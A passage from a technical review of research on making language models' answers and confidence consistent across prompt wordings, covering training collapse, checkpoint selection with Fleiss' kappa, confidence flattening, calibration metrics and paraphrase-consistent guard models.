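Zhou and colleagues developed swarm distillation, which trains a model to match its predictions under one wording of a prompt to its predictions under another, without using correct answers. Their first safeguard against collapse was to train only small adapters, with about 1.7 million parameters for a model of 3 billion, so that the model could not move far from its original behaviour. This made collapse less likely, but on some datasets the model still collapsed after learning well for a while.

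Their second safeguard was to choose a version of the model from before the collapse. The loss can't identify that version, because the loss is lowest after the collapse. They used Fleiss' kappa instead, which compares the agreement between wordings with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}.$$

$\bar P$ is the share of pairs of wordings that lead to the same answer. $\bar P_e$ is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the whole set match, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's share.

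Suppose two imaginary models answer 100 yes/no questions in two wordings each, and both models agree with themselves on 98.

| Model | Both "Yes" | Both "No" | Split | $\bar P$ | $\bar P_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 49 | 49 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 99% "Yes" | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

The second model answered "No" twice in 200 answers, and both times it answered "Yes" to the other wording, so its agreement is no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues saw kappa fall steadily whenever a model collapsed, so they kept the version from just before the decline began.

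The table gives accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter T0 model, with predictions averaged over prompts. The last column is the mean over all 11 datasets.

| Training | RTE | COPA | WSC | Mean of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 78.0 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| All weights | 59.6 | 54.0 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Adapters only | 54.0 | 82.7 | 36.5 | 49.3 |
| All weights, version chosen by kappa | 75.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 53.7 |
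| Adapters, version chosen by kappa | 75.2 | 82.7 | 58.3 | 54.8 |

When the researchers trained all the weights without using kappa to choose which version of the model to keep, the model collapsed on almost every dataset. Choosing by kappa recovered more accuracy than using adapters, and using both worked best on average.

Kappa is still an unreliable guide to accuracy. On WSC, it rose from 0.26 to 0.46 with the full method while accuracy fell by 11 points, so the model was giving the same wrong answer across wordings more often. On the easiest ANLI dataset, kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.15 while accuracy rose by 4 points. Kappa also doesn't measure confidence. If a model's confidence in every answer fell from 0.9 to 0.51 and its answers stayed the same, kappa would not change.

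Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement can collapse in a similar way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own samples. After long training, the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on new questions collapsed. The model was producing essentially random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the prompt.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested two ways to make collapse less likely. The first rewards an answer to the original question if it matches the majority answer to a rephrased version, and vice versa. The second takes the majority answer from a slowly updated copy of the model. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the rephrased questions and 92.4% with the slow copy, compared with 89.8% with ordinary majority voting. Training was also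 more stable. But a model that gave one answer to everything would still earn the full reward under either method, so collapse remains possible even if training is less likely to lead to it.

In a milder failure, the model becomes certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start. Its answers would still vary between questions, but its samples would agree completely on every question, so agreement would be useless as a measure of confidence. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses this case for a single problem and finds that a fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent it under GRPO, but only if the bonus is added before the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. This is probably because the rewards vary less as the samples become alike, so the division magnifies the agreement reward but not a bonus added later.

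Knowing the correct answers to a small share of prompts may be enough to keep training from collapsing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with rewards from an evaluator model, and accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% or 10% of prompts prevented this. The reward was the evaluator's judgement rather than agreement between wordings, so a consistency loss might need a different proportion.

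### How confidence can flatten gradually

Collapse is easy to notice when a model answers "Yes" to everything. A moderate consistency penalty can have a subtler effect and shrink the differences in confidence between questions, as a simple calculation illustrates.

Let an answer's true chance of being correct be $b + s$, where $b$ is the average accuracy and $s$ is how far this question lies above or below it. The model detects $s$ only with some noise $n$, which depends on the wording. Its confidence is

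$$c = b + a(s + n),$$

and training chooses the multiplier $a$. If $s$ has variance $S$, $n$ has variance $N$, and the two are unrelated, the expected Brier score exceeds its unavoidable minimum by $(1-a)^2 S + a^2 N$. The variance of confidence across wordings is $a^2 N$. Adding $L$ times this variance to the Brier score gives a total of

$$(1-a)^2 S + (1+L)\,a^2 N,$$

which is lowest at

$$a = \frac{S}{S + N(1+L)}.$$

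The table uses $b = 0.6$, $S = 0.04$ and $N = 0.01$.

| Weight $L$ | $a$ | Standard deviation across wordings | Average confidence at a true chance of 0.8 | Average confidence at a true chance of 0.4 | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.028 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.040 |

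Even without a penalty, a model should shrink its confidence partway toward 0.6, because its signal is noisy. At $L = 20$, confidence is five times as stable as at $L = 0$, but the gap between an easy and a hard question is also only a fifth as large. Multiplying every deviation from 0.6 by five would restore both the original confidence and its instability.

AUROC would not reveal the problem, because the ranking of answers is the same for any positive $a$. The Brier score would, but computing it requires the correct answers. Without them, a developer could measure the share of the variance in confidence that lies between questions rather than between wordings. This share is $S/(S+N) = 0.80$ in each of the first three rows, so the heavier penalty has not reduced the variation between wordings relative to the variation between questions. The share is a rough counterpart of kappa for confidence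 and, like kappa, can be high for a model that is consistently wrong.

The solution is to learn features that depend less on wording, which reduces $N$ itself. If $N$ fell to 0.001, the share would rise to 0.98. Even at $L = 20$, $a$ would then be 0.66 and the excess Brier score 0.005, lower than in any row of the table. A consistency penalty can encourage such learning, but the incentive weakens if the penalty is too strong. In this example, the benefit of removing a little noise is $(1+L)a^2$ per unit of $N$, which rises from 0.64 at $L = 0$ to 1 at $L = 3$ and falls to 0.54 at $L = 20$. It falls because confidence becomes nearly flat, which leaves little movement for better features to remove.

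A real model isn't limited to a single multiplier, so these figures don't predict what a particular weight will do. Sadanandan and Behzadan's adapter results suggest that the choice of layers affects which route training takes. On validation questions, all their versions eliminated flips, but adapters in the first 11 layers reduced the difference in log-odds by 86%, compared with 63% for adapters near the end. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes stop the wording from having an effect, instead of correcting for it later.

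### When a model writes only a few numbers

Flattening does more lasting damage to verbalized confidence. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% would report averages of 0.63 and 0.57 as 65% and 55%, but smaller differences would disappear, and rescaling could not recover them.

Models often use even fewer numbers than that. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on all of SST-2, a sentiment test. The model used only eight values, from 60% to 98%, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. At that rate, it would give the same number for two wordings of a question more than a quarter of the time, even if its confidence in one were unrelated to its confidence in the other.

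The model had no confidence training, and part of the lost detail remained in its token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered it by averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the confidence is 87 + 4 = 91%. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four test sets, but on average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE barely changed. The finer scale helps mainly with setting thresholds. On SST-2, it reduces the share of answers a user would have to reject to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%.

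Training with a calibration reward doesn't necessarily broaden the range of confidence values a model uses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured Qwen3-8B before and after three kinds of training, which were RLCR; CoCA, which asks for confidence before the answer; and DCPO, which combines the correctness of each answer with the model's success rate on the question. ECE fell from 24–26% to 8–14%, but AUROC also fell, from about 71–74% to 64–68%. The models had moved the few confidence values they used most closer to average accuracy without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

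This is a related failure rather than the same one, because none of these rewards penalises differences between wordings. The paper explains it through the way reinforcement learning samples confidence values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for it, and $J$ the average reward. The gradient on that value's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is

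$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the right confidence is 60%, but the model writes 95% with probability 0.99 and 60% with probability 0.01. The gradient toward 60% is 0.0012. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.031, so saturation at 95% makes it about 25 times smaller.

In the same paper's final benchmarks, however, average AUROC on eight sets of mathematical questions was higher after RLCR (82.4%) than for the untrained model (71.9%). Four of the five calibration methods the paper tested improved AUROC on these sets. The decline during training may partly reflect a different mix of questions, so it indicates a possible risk rather than a general result. The model still used a narrow range of confidence values after RLCR, with three values accounting for about two-thirds of replies.

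The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

1. The model answers each question 50 times, and a program checks the answers.
2. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between its own correctness (1 or 0) and the question's success rate. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. These targets average 0.6, so the right confidence for the question as a whole is unchanged.
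3. The program selects equal numbers of examples for each of 100 target values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to write the confidence targets for all responses but copies the reasoning and answers only from correct ones.

The table shows the effect on RLCR. The general questions come from eight sets unlike the mathematical training data.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
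|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

Average Brier scores, ECE and AUROC improved for all five reinforcement-learning methods, on both kinds of question. The models also gave a wider range of confidence values. On the general questions, RLCR's confidence values were as varied as if the model used 7 different values equally often, and starting RLCR from CalibSFT raised that number to 73.

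More varied confidence values are not necessarily more informative, though. When the researchers skipped step 3, CalibSFT alone produced the variety of only 3 values instead of 30, yet its AUROC was slightly higher (81.7% against 79.9%) and its Brier score slightly better. The case for balancing is that it gives later reinforcement learning more values to try. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* took similar precautions in supervised training, reducing the number of questions on which all samples agreed and adding noise to the confidence targets, so that the model would not memorise a few numbers.

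### A low calibration error with no information

A flattened model can have a very low ECE. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a simplified version of CoCA and measured an ECE of 0.023 on mathematical problems, but an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to guessing. The model was right 82.8% of the time, so always stating 82.8% would give a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142, almost the same as the measured 0.143. The paper's own method had a similar ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797 and a Brier score of 0.115.

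In that method, the model states its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Training pushes the first number toward the model's success rate on the question, which is the same for every sampled response. If the first number also varies little between samples, its reward hardly varies either, and the reward for correct answers dominates the training. In early attempts, the first number collapsed to a few values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training only that number for the first 100 to 400 steps. A consistency reward could have the same problem, because it also gives nearly identical scores to samples that are already alike.

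Too few labels can have a similar effect. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that a method trained only on correctness labels still had a low ECE when labels were scarce, but a worse AUROC, probably because it had learned little more than the average accuracy.

### Which safeguards have been tested on confidence

Another approach is to reward variety directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at each step of a simulated household task, how likely it was to succeed in the end. The reward combined a Brier term with 0.1 times $4c(1-c)$, which is highest at a confidence of 0.5 and keeps the model away from 0 and 1. But this also flattens confidence. If the true chance is $p$, the reward is highest at

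$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4},$$

so an agent with a 90% chance of success does best to state 79%. An alternative term rewards distance from the average confidence of the other attempts at the same task, and it errs in the opposite direction. If that average is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.7, the best reply is about 0.77.

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in the live agent. AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for training on the reply format alone. The alternative term gave the largest gain, although the margins of error overlap. Every version had one of the two terms, so the experiment can't show whether either was necessary.

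| Safeguard | Needs correct answers | What the study measured | Compared wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy term (Sadanandan and Behzadan) | yes | answers, log-odds | yes |
| Adapters and kappa (Zhou and colleagues) | no | answers | yes |
| Rephrased questions or a slow copy (Zhang and colleagues) | no | answers | in training only |
| True answers for a few prompts (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) | for 1–10% | answers | no |
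| CalibSFT | yes | ECE, Brier score, AUROC | no |
| Separate first stage (Finlay and colleagues) | yes | ECE, Brier score, AUROC | no |
| Reward for variety (Hathidara) | yes | ECE, AUROC | no |

The safeguards tested across different wordings mostly protect answers, and those tested on confidence were tested with only one wording at a time. The medical study comes closest to covering both, but beyond answer accuracy, it did not measure whether the steadier log-odds still separated right answers from wrong ones.

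For now, the case for the accuracy term is strongest because it penalizes constant outputs instead of merely making them harder to reach. A proper scoring rule likewise penalizes constant stated confidence, and CalibSFT makes it easier for the model to respond to that rule. When labels are scarce, kappa is worth tracking as a simple warning sign of constant outputs.

Choosing which version of a model to keep also deserves more care than it usually gets. Finlay and colleagues ranked versions by ECE and AUROC together, which rules out a model that always states its average accuracy. Consistency would be simple to add to that ranking, but the Brier score should be added too, because a heavy consistency penalty can narrow the range of confidence scores without changing AUROC.

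## Whether consistent confidence is better calibrated

Developers need correct answers to measure a model's calibration, but not its consistency. If training for consistency also improved calibration, they could improve calibration using questions without known answers. Cox and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They argue that a model whose answers depend on phrasing has overfitted to particular wordings, so its confidence under one phrasing is a poor guide to its uncertainty about the underlying question. They treat the average over all phrasings as the model's true distribution of answers.

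That average may fairly summarize the model's uncertainty and still not match how often its answers are correct. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, acknowledges this limit. The model can compute the targets in the paper's earlier examples itself, but a calibration target requires correct answers from an outside source.

### Either property without the other

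A model that always states 95% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly consistent, and its ECE is 0.35.

The opposite case can occur only when two wordings bring out different information. Suppose a model answers four equally common types of question and gives the same answers under wordings A and B.

| Question type | Accuracy | Confidence, wording A | Confidence, wording B | Average confidence |
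|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under wording A, the model can separate types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4, but it can't tell type 1 from type 2. Their average accuracy is 0.7, so the calibrated confidence for both is 0.7. Under wording B, the model separates types 1 and 3 from types 2 and 4 in the same way. The ECE is zero under each wording, but the model's confidence differs between wordings by 0.4 on half of the questions. Neither wording is clumsier than the other, so the model has no better wording to copy.

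Similar calibration scores across templates are therefore poor evidence of stable confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on PopQA with several paraphrased templates. The Brier scores for the model's stated confidence had overlapping 95% intervals, and ECE varied only slightly. Wordings A and B would appear even more stable, since they would have identical scores on both measures.

### What disagreement costs

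Disagreement does have a cost in the Brier score. Let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be the confidences in one fixed answer under $K$ wordings, $\bar p$ their average, and $y$ the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The cross terms cancel as they did in the scoring-rule calculation, which used the true chance $q$ in place of $y$. With $y$, the identity holds for each answer, however badly calibrated the model is.

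So the mean Brier score across wordings equals the Brier score of the average confidence plus the variance in confidence across wordings. In the four-type example, each wording scores 0.21 and the average confidence scores 0.19. The difference of 0.02 is the average variance over the four types, since the variance is 0.04 on types 2 and 3 and zero on the others.

The identity also limits what consistency can achieve by itself. If confidence varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1, removing all of that variation improves the Brier score by 0.01, and any larger gain has to come from a better average confidence. The model that always states 95% has a Brier score of 0.3625, of which 0.1225 comes from overconfidence and none from inconsistency.

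### Why the average can be too cautious

Averaging lowered the Brier score in the example but raised ECE from 0 to 0.10. The average gives type 1 a confidence of 0.7 when its accuracy is 0.9, and type 4 a confidence of 0.3 when its accuracy is 0.1.

This is an instance of a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated. For equal weights, a short argument shows why. If wording $k$ is calibrated, then $E[y\,p_k] = E[p_k^2]$, because a share $p_k$ of the answers at confidence $p_k$ are correct. Averaging over wordings gives

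$$E[y\,\bar p] = E[\bar p^2] + E[V],$$

where $V$ is the variance across wordings. A calibrated average would need $E[y\,\bar p] = E[\bar p^2]$, which is possible only if $V$ is always zero.

The sign of the extra term makes the average underconfident, meaning that accuracy rises faster than the average confidence. The best straight-line correction multiplies each deviation from overall accuracy by $1 + E[V]/\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)$. In the example, both variances are 0.02, so the factor is 2. The correction changes 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1, which lowers the Brier score further, to 0.17. Ranjan and Gneiting propose a more flexible, nonlinear correction. Fitting either correction requires labelled answers.

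The theorem assumes calibrated forecasts, but most language models are overconfident. Suppose wordings A and B separated the same types but gave 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Their averages for the four types would be 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which equal the accuracies.

| Starting point | Brier score, one wording | Brier score, average | ECE, one wording | ECE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
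| Calibrated wordings | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Overconfident wordings | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 |

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, explain that simple averaging succeeds because it tends to spread forecasts out, which helps when the original forecasts were too narrow. This fits the results for paraphrases and option orders, where averaging usually reduced the ECE of overconfident models. If a model's calibration has already been improved, averaging will probably help less and may do some harm. The harm grows with disagreement between forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), so averaging over very different paraphrases carries more risk of underconfidence than averaging over mild ones.

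### When confidence ought to fall

The main objection to consistency as a goal is that when a model generates a new answer for each wording, its confidence should be lower for wordings that cause more mistakes. Suppose a model correctly answers "Astana" with a confidence of 0.8 under one wording and incorrectly answers "Almaty" with a confidence of 0.2 under another. The Brier penalty is 0.04 in both cases. Training that forced both confidences to 0.5 would raise each penalty to 0.25.

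Faghih and colleagues measured how often correctness depends on wording. They paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and removed random sampling, so any change was due to the wording alone. The table gives some of their results in percent. A "changed label" means that the original wording led to a different grade than the majority of wordings did. A "conflict" means that a question received at least two different grades.

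| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with a changed label | Questions with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 58.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 21.8 | 47.2 |

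Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points across wordings, and never by more than 7.3, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A model's average confidence should therefore barely change either. The objection is stronger for individual questions. On nearly half of the GSM8K problems, Qwen3-0.6B's answers were graded correct under some wordings and incorrect under others, so its confidence could differ between those wordings and still be calibrated.

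The conflict rates somewhat overstate the problem on factual questions, where answers could be graded "not attempted" as well as right or wrong. Qwen3-1.7B was right on about 1% of SimpleQA questions, so most of its conflicts there must be between a wrong answer and no answer. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of the pairs they checked asked the same thing, but if 4% of paraphrases were faulty, 18% of five-paraphrase sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Stricter checks with several judges did not change the paper's conclusions, however. Because the study graded answers and did not measure confidence, it can show where confidence should change between paraphrases, but not whether it does.

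Comparing confidence in the same answer across wordings keeps $y$, the answer's correctness, fixed, so the Brier identity applies. If the model generates a new answer for each wording, $y$ can change, the cross term no longer cancels, and differences in confidence can improve the Brier score.

Keeping confidence in a given answer consistent across wordings even produces the drop that the objection calls for. If a model's confidence in Astana is 0.8 under every wording, its confidence in Almaty can be at most 0.2, since only one city can be the capital. So when an awkward phrasing leads it to answer "Almaty", its confidence in that answer should be low. This works only if confidences in rival answers add up to no more than 1, but in tests by Matta and colleagues, stated confidences were far from meeting this condition. A consistency penalty should therefore apply to a supplied answer, or to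 wordings whose answers match, and should not penalize a change of answer.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues built the most complete set of measures for this purpose. They write confidence as $f(y, x, t)$, where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question and $t$ the prompt's instruction, and define three properties with a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

- *Robustness*: for any two equivalent instructions, confidence in the same answer differs by at most $\varepsilon$.
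- *Stability*: for any two answers with the same meaning, such as "Astana" and "the city of Astana", confidence under one instruction differs by at most $\varepsilon$.
- *Sensitivity*: for any two answers with different meanings, confidence differs by more than $\varepsilon$.

Robustness and stability are each one minus an average standard deviation. For stability and sensitivity, the model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning. Stability is calculated from the largest group. Sensitivity is the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, minus the average difference within the largest group, taken as an absolute value.

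Suppose two answers say "Astana", with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, and one says "Almaty", with 0.3. The Astana confidences have a standard deviation of 0.05, so stability is 0.95. Sensitivity is the average difference between the groups (0.55) minus the average difference within the Astana group (0.05, counting each answer's comparison with itself), which gives 0.50. Neither measure uses the correct answer, so a model that gave Almaty the higher confidence could score just as well.

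#### Constant predictors in a simulation

To show what the usual metrics miss, the paper simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has a random probability, between 0 and 1, of being answered correctly. The table gives the scores of four artificial confidence estimators.

| Estimator | Confidence it gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
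| Oracle | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant for each question | the question's chance of a correct answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 or 0, drawn with that chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Constant for all questions | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The estimator that uses only each question's difficulty is well calibrated, stable and good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83. But it would give Astana and Almaty the same confidence, because they are answers to the same question, so it can't help choose between them. Xia and colleagues call such a method uninformative in practice. That seems too harsh, because it can still help someone decide which questions to pass to an expert.

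#### Ten methods on eleven models

The main experiment tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-4o families. The open models had 7 to 123 billion parameters. The experiment used four sets of factual questions, each with 1,000 test questions. The table shows average results on one of these sets, PopQA.

| Method | Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
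|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Boosted probability | the same, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Platt scaling | sequence likelihood, rescaled with labelled answers | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | probability of "True" | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
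| Verbalized confidence | stated number | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Calib1 | a separate trained model | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Attention score | a statistic of the attention heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | a statistic of the hidden states | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| P(IK) | probe at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
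| SAPLMA | probe at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Every method scored at least 0.92 on robustness but no more than 0.25 on sensitivity. Only P(True) and sequence likelihood beat the 0.18 sensitivity that random confidence scored in the simulation. P(IK) scores zero on sensitivity by design, because it is computed from the question before the model answers.

Verbalized confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but the worst ECE and Brier score in the table. The Brier identity implies that removing its remaining variation could have lowered its Brier score of 0.59 by at most 0.01. Its average standard deviation was 0.02, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most half their standard deviation, because that standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. SAPLMA was the least robust method but had the best Brier score and AUROC. It did less well on TriviaQA, where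 its Brier score was 0.28 and several more robust methods reached 0.23.

Comparing sequence likelihood with Platt scaling, which passes the same likelihoods through a fitted curve, shows a confounder. Platt scaling improved ECE from 0.39 to 0.28 and robustness from 0.95 to 0.99, while AUROC stayed at 0.84. Confidence varied about five times less across prompts, and sensitivity fell by about the same factor. Compressing confidence toward typical accuracy can therefore improve calibration and consistency together, even though the model has learned nothing about paraphrases.

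High robustness scores also partly reflect how the test was designed. On PopQA, only 64% of prompts produced an answer that matched the default prompt's, and the score excludes the rest. The share was 70% on Natural Questions and 86 to 88% on the other two datasets. For verbalized confidence, the main test varied the instruction to answer but kept the elicitation prompt the same, so the model rated the same answer under nearly the same instructions. Varying the elicitation prompt instead lowered average robustness from 0.986 to 0.913, which corresponds to a sixfold rise in the standard deviation.

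An average can also hide severe failures on single questions. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to all ten prompts asking which element has the symbol Ti and takes its name from Greek mythology, but it stated a confidence of 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five.

#### Weak links to calibration

Xia and colleagues then tested whether methods that do well on one metric also do well on another. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of method pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, so a negative $\tau$ in those rows means that methods that do better on one property tend to do better on the other.

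| | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | −0.33 | −0.25 | 0.26 |

A $\tau$ of −0.10 between robustness and ECE means that the more robust of two cases has the lower ECE about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Robustness had no detectable link to the Brier score (95% interval −0.05 to 0.08). It was associated with worse discrimination, as expected if many robust methods assign nearly the same confidence to everything. By comparison, $\tau$ was 0.64 between ECE and the Brier score and −0.80 between stability and sensitivity.

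This is good evidence that a consistency score can't replace a calibration score for choosing among existing methods. It is weaker evidence about training, because a method that is already consistent may differ in many ways from one that a developer has made more consistent.

### A training study that measured both

Training studies rarely report both consistency and calibration before and after training. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, fine-tuned models and measured consistency as the spread of accuracy across question variants. Jiang and Zhai's logic experiment allows only a rough estimate, which suggests that overconfidence grew slightly as answers became more consistent.

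*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It studies guard models, which read a chatbot's response and give a token-probability confidence in the label "safe". The paraphrases are of the response. One model gave 0.41 to the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" and 0.98 to an equivalent refusal.

Their method needs no labels. For each set of paraphrases, it computes one target score and trains small adapters to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and the target. The researchers compared the mean, the median and a "skew-aware" target, which is a percentile chosen by the shape of the scores' distribution after conversion to log-odds. It is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and the 40th if the scores are symmetric.

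The table shows results for the skew-aware target. A flip means at least one paraphrase changed the label, and the rates are averages over responses the model had scored as unsafe, ambiguous or safe. The last column gives the temperature that best corrected the scores afterwards. A temperature above 1 means the scores were too extreme, and a temperature below 1 means they were not extreme enough. The temperature search stopped at 5.

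| Guard model | Flips | ECE | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 0.283 → 0.185 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.256 → 0.183 | 5.0 → 3.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 0.047 → 0.089 | 1.1 → 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 0.087 → 0.127 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.483 → 0.423 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
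| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 0.483 → 0.444 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

Flips fell in all six models, and average ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.242. But ECE rose in both Granite models, nearly doubling in the smaller one. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model had the second-largest relative drop in flips of the six, so a lack of consistency can't explain its higher ECE. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that there is "a fundamental connection" between consistency and calibration, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

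A model's calibration before training predicts the outcome better. The four poorly calibrated models improved and the two well-calibrated ones got worse, as the pooling theorem would suggest when training pulls paraphrases toward a common central score. The temperatures also fit this pattern, since the Granite models needed almost no correction before training and were underconfident after it, while the Llama models became less overconfident. Six models from three families are a small sample, but the agreement with theory makes the explanation plausible.

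Other targets also produced consistency without better calibration. Training toward the mean often gave the fewest flips, but average ECE stayed at 0.273 and accuracy fell. Training toward the median raised ECE to 0.287. Pinneri and Louizos report that training toward the mean pushed scores toward "safe" in general, which trivially reduces flips. The skew-aware target leans toward "unsafe", and part of its advantage may come from correcting the bias toward "safe" rather than from agreement between paraphrases.

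The trained models might only need rescaling. With the best temperature applied before and after training, the larger Granite model improved from 0.087 to 0.045, but the smaller one got worse, from 0.056 to 0.073. The other four improved, but their untrained versions had all hit the temperature limit of 5, so the comparison favours training. Pinneri and Louizos prove in their appendix that dividing log-odds by a temperature can't change any label at a threshold of 0.5. It only moves responses into and out of the group with ambiguous scores. They nonetheless claim that calibration improves consistency, because rescaling cut ShieldGemma's flips in that group from 50% to 3%.

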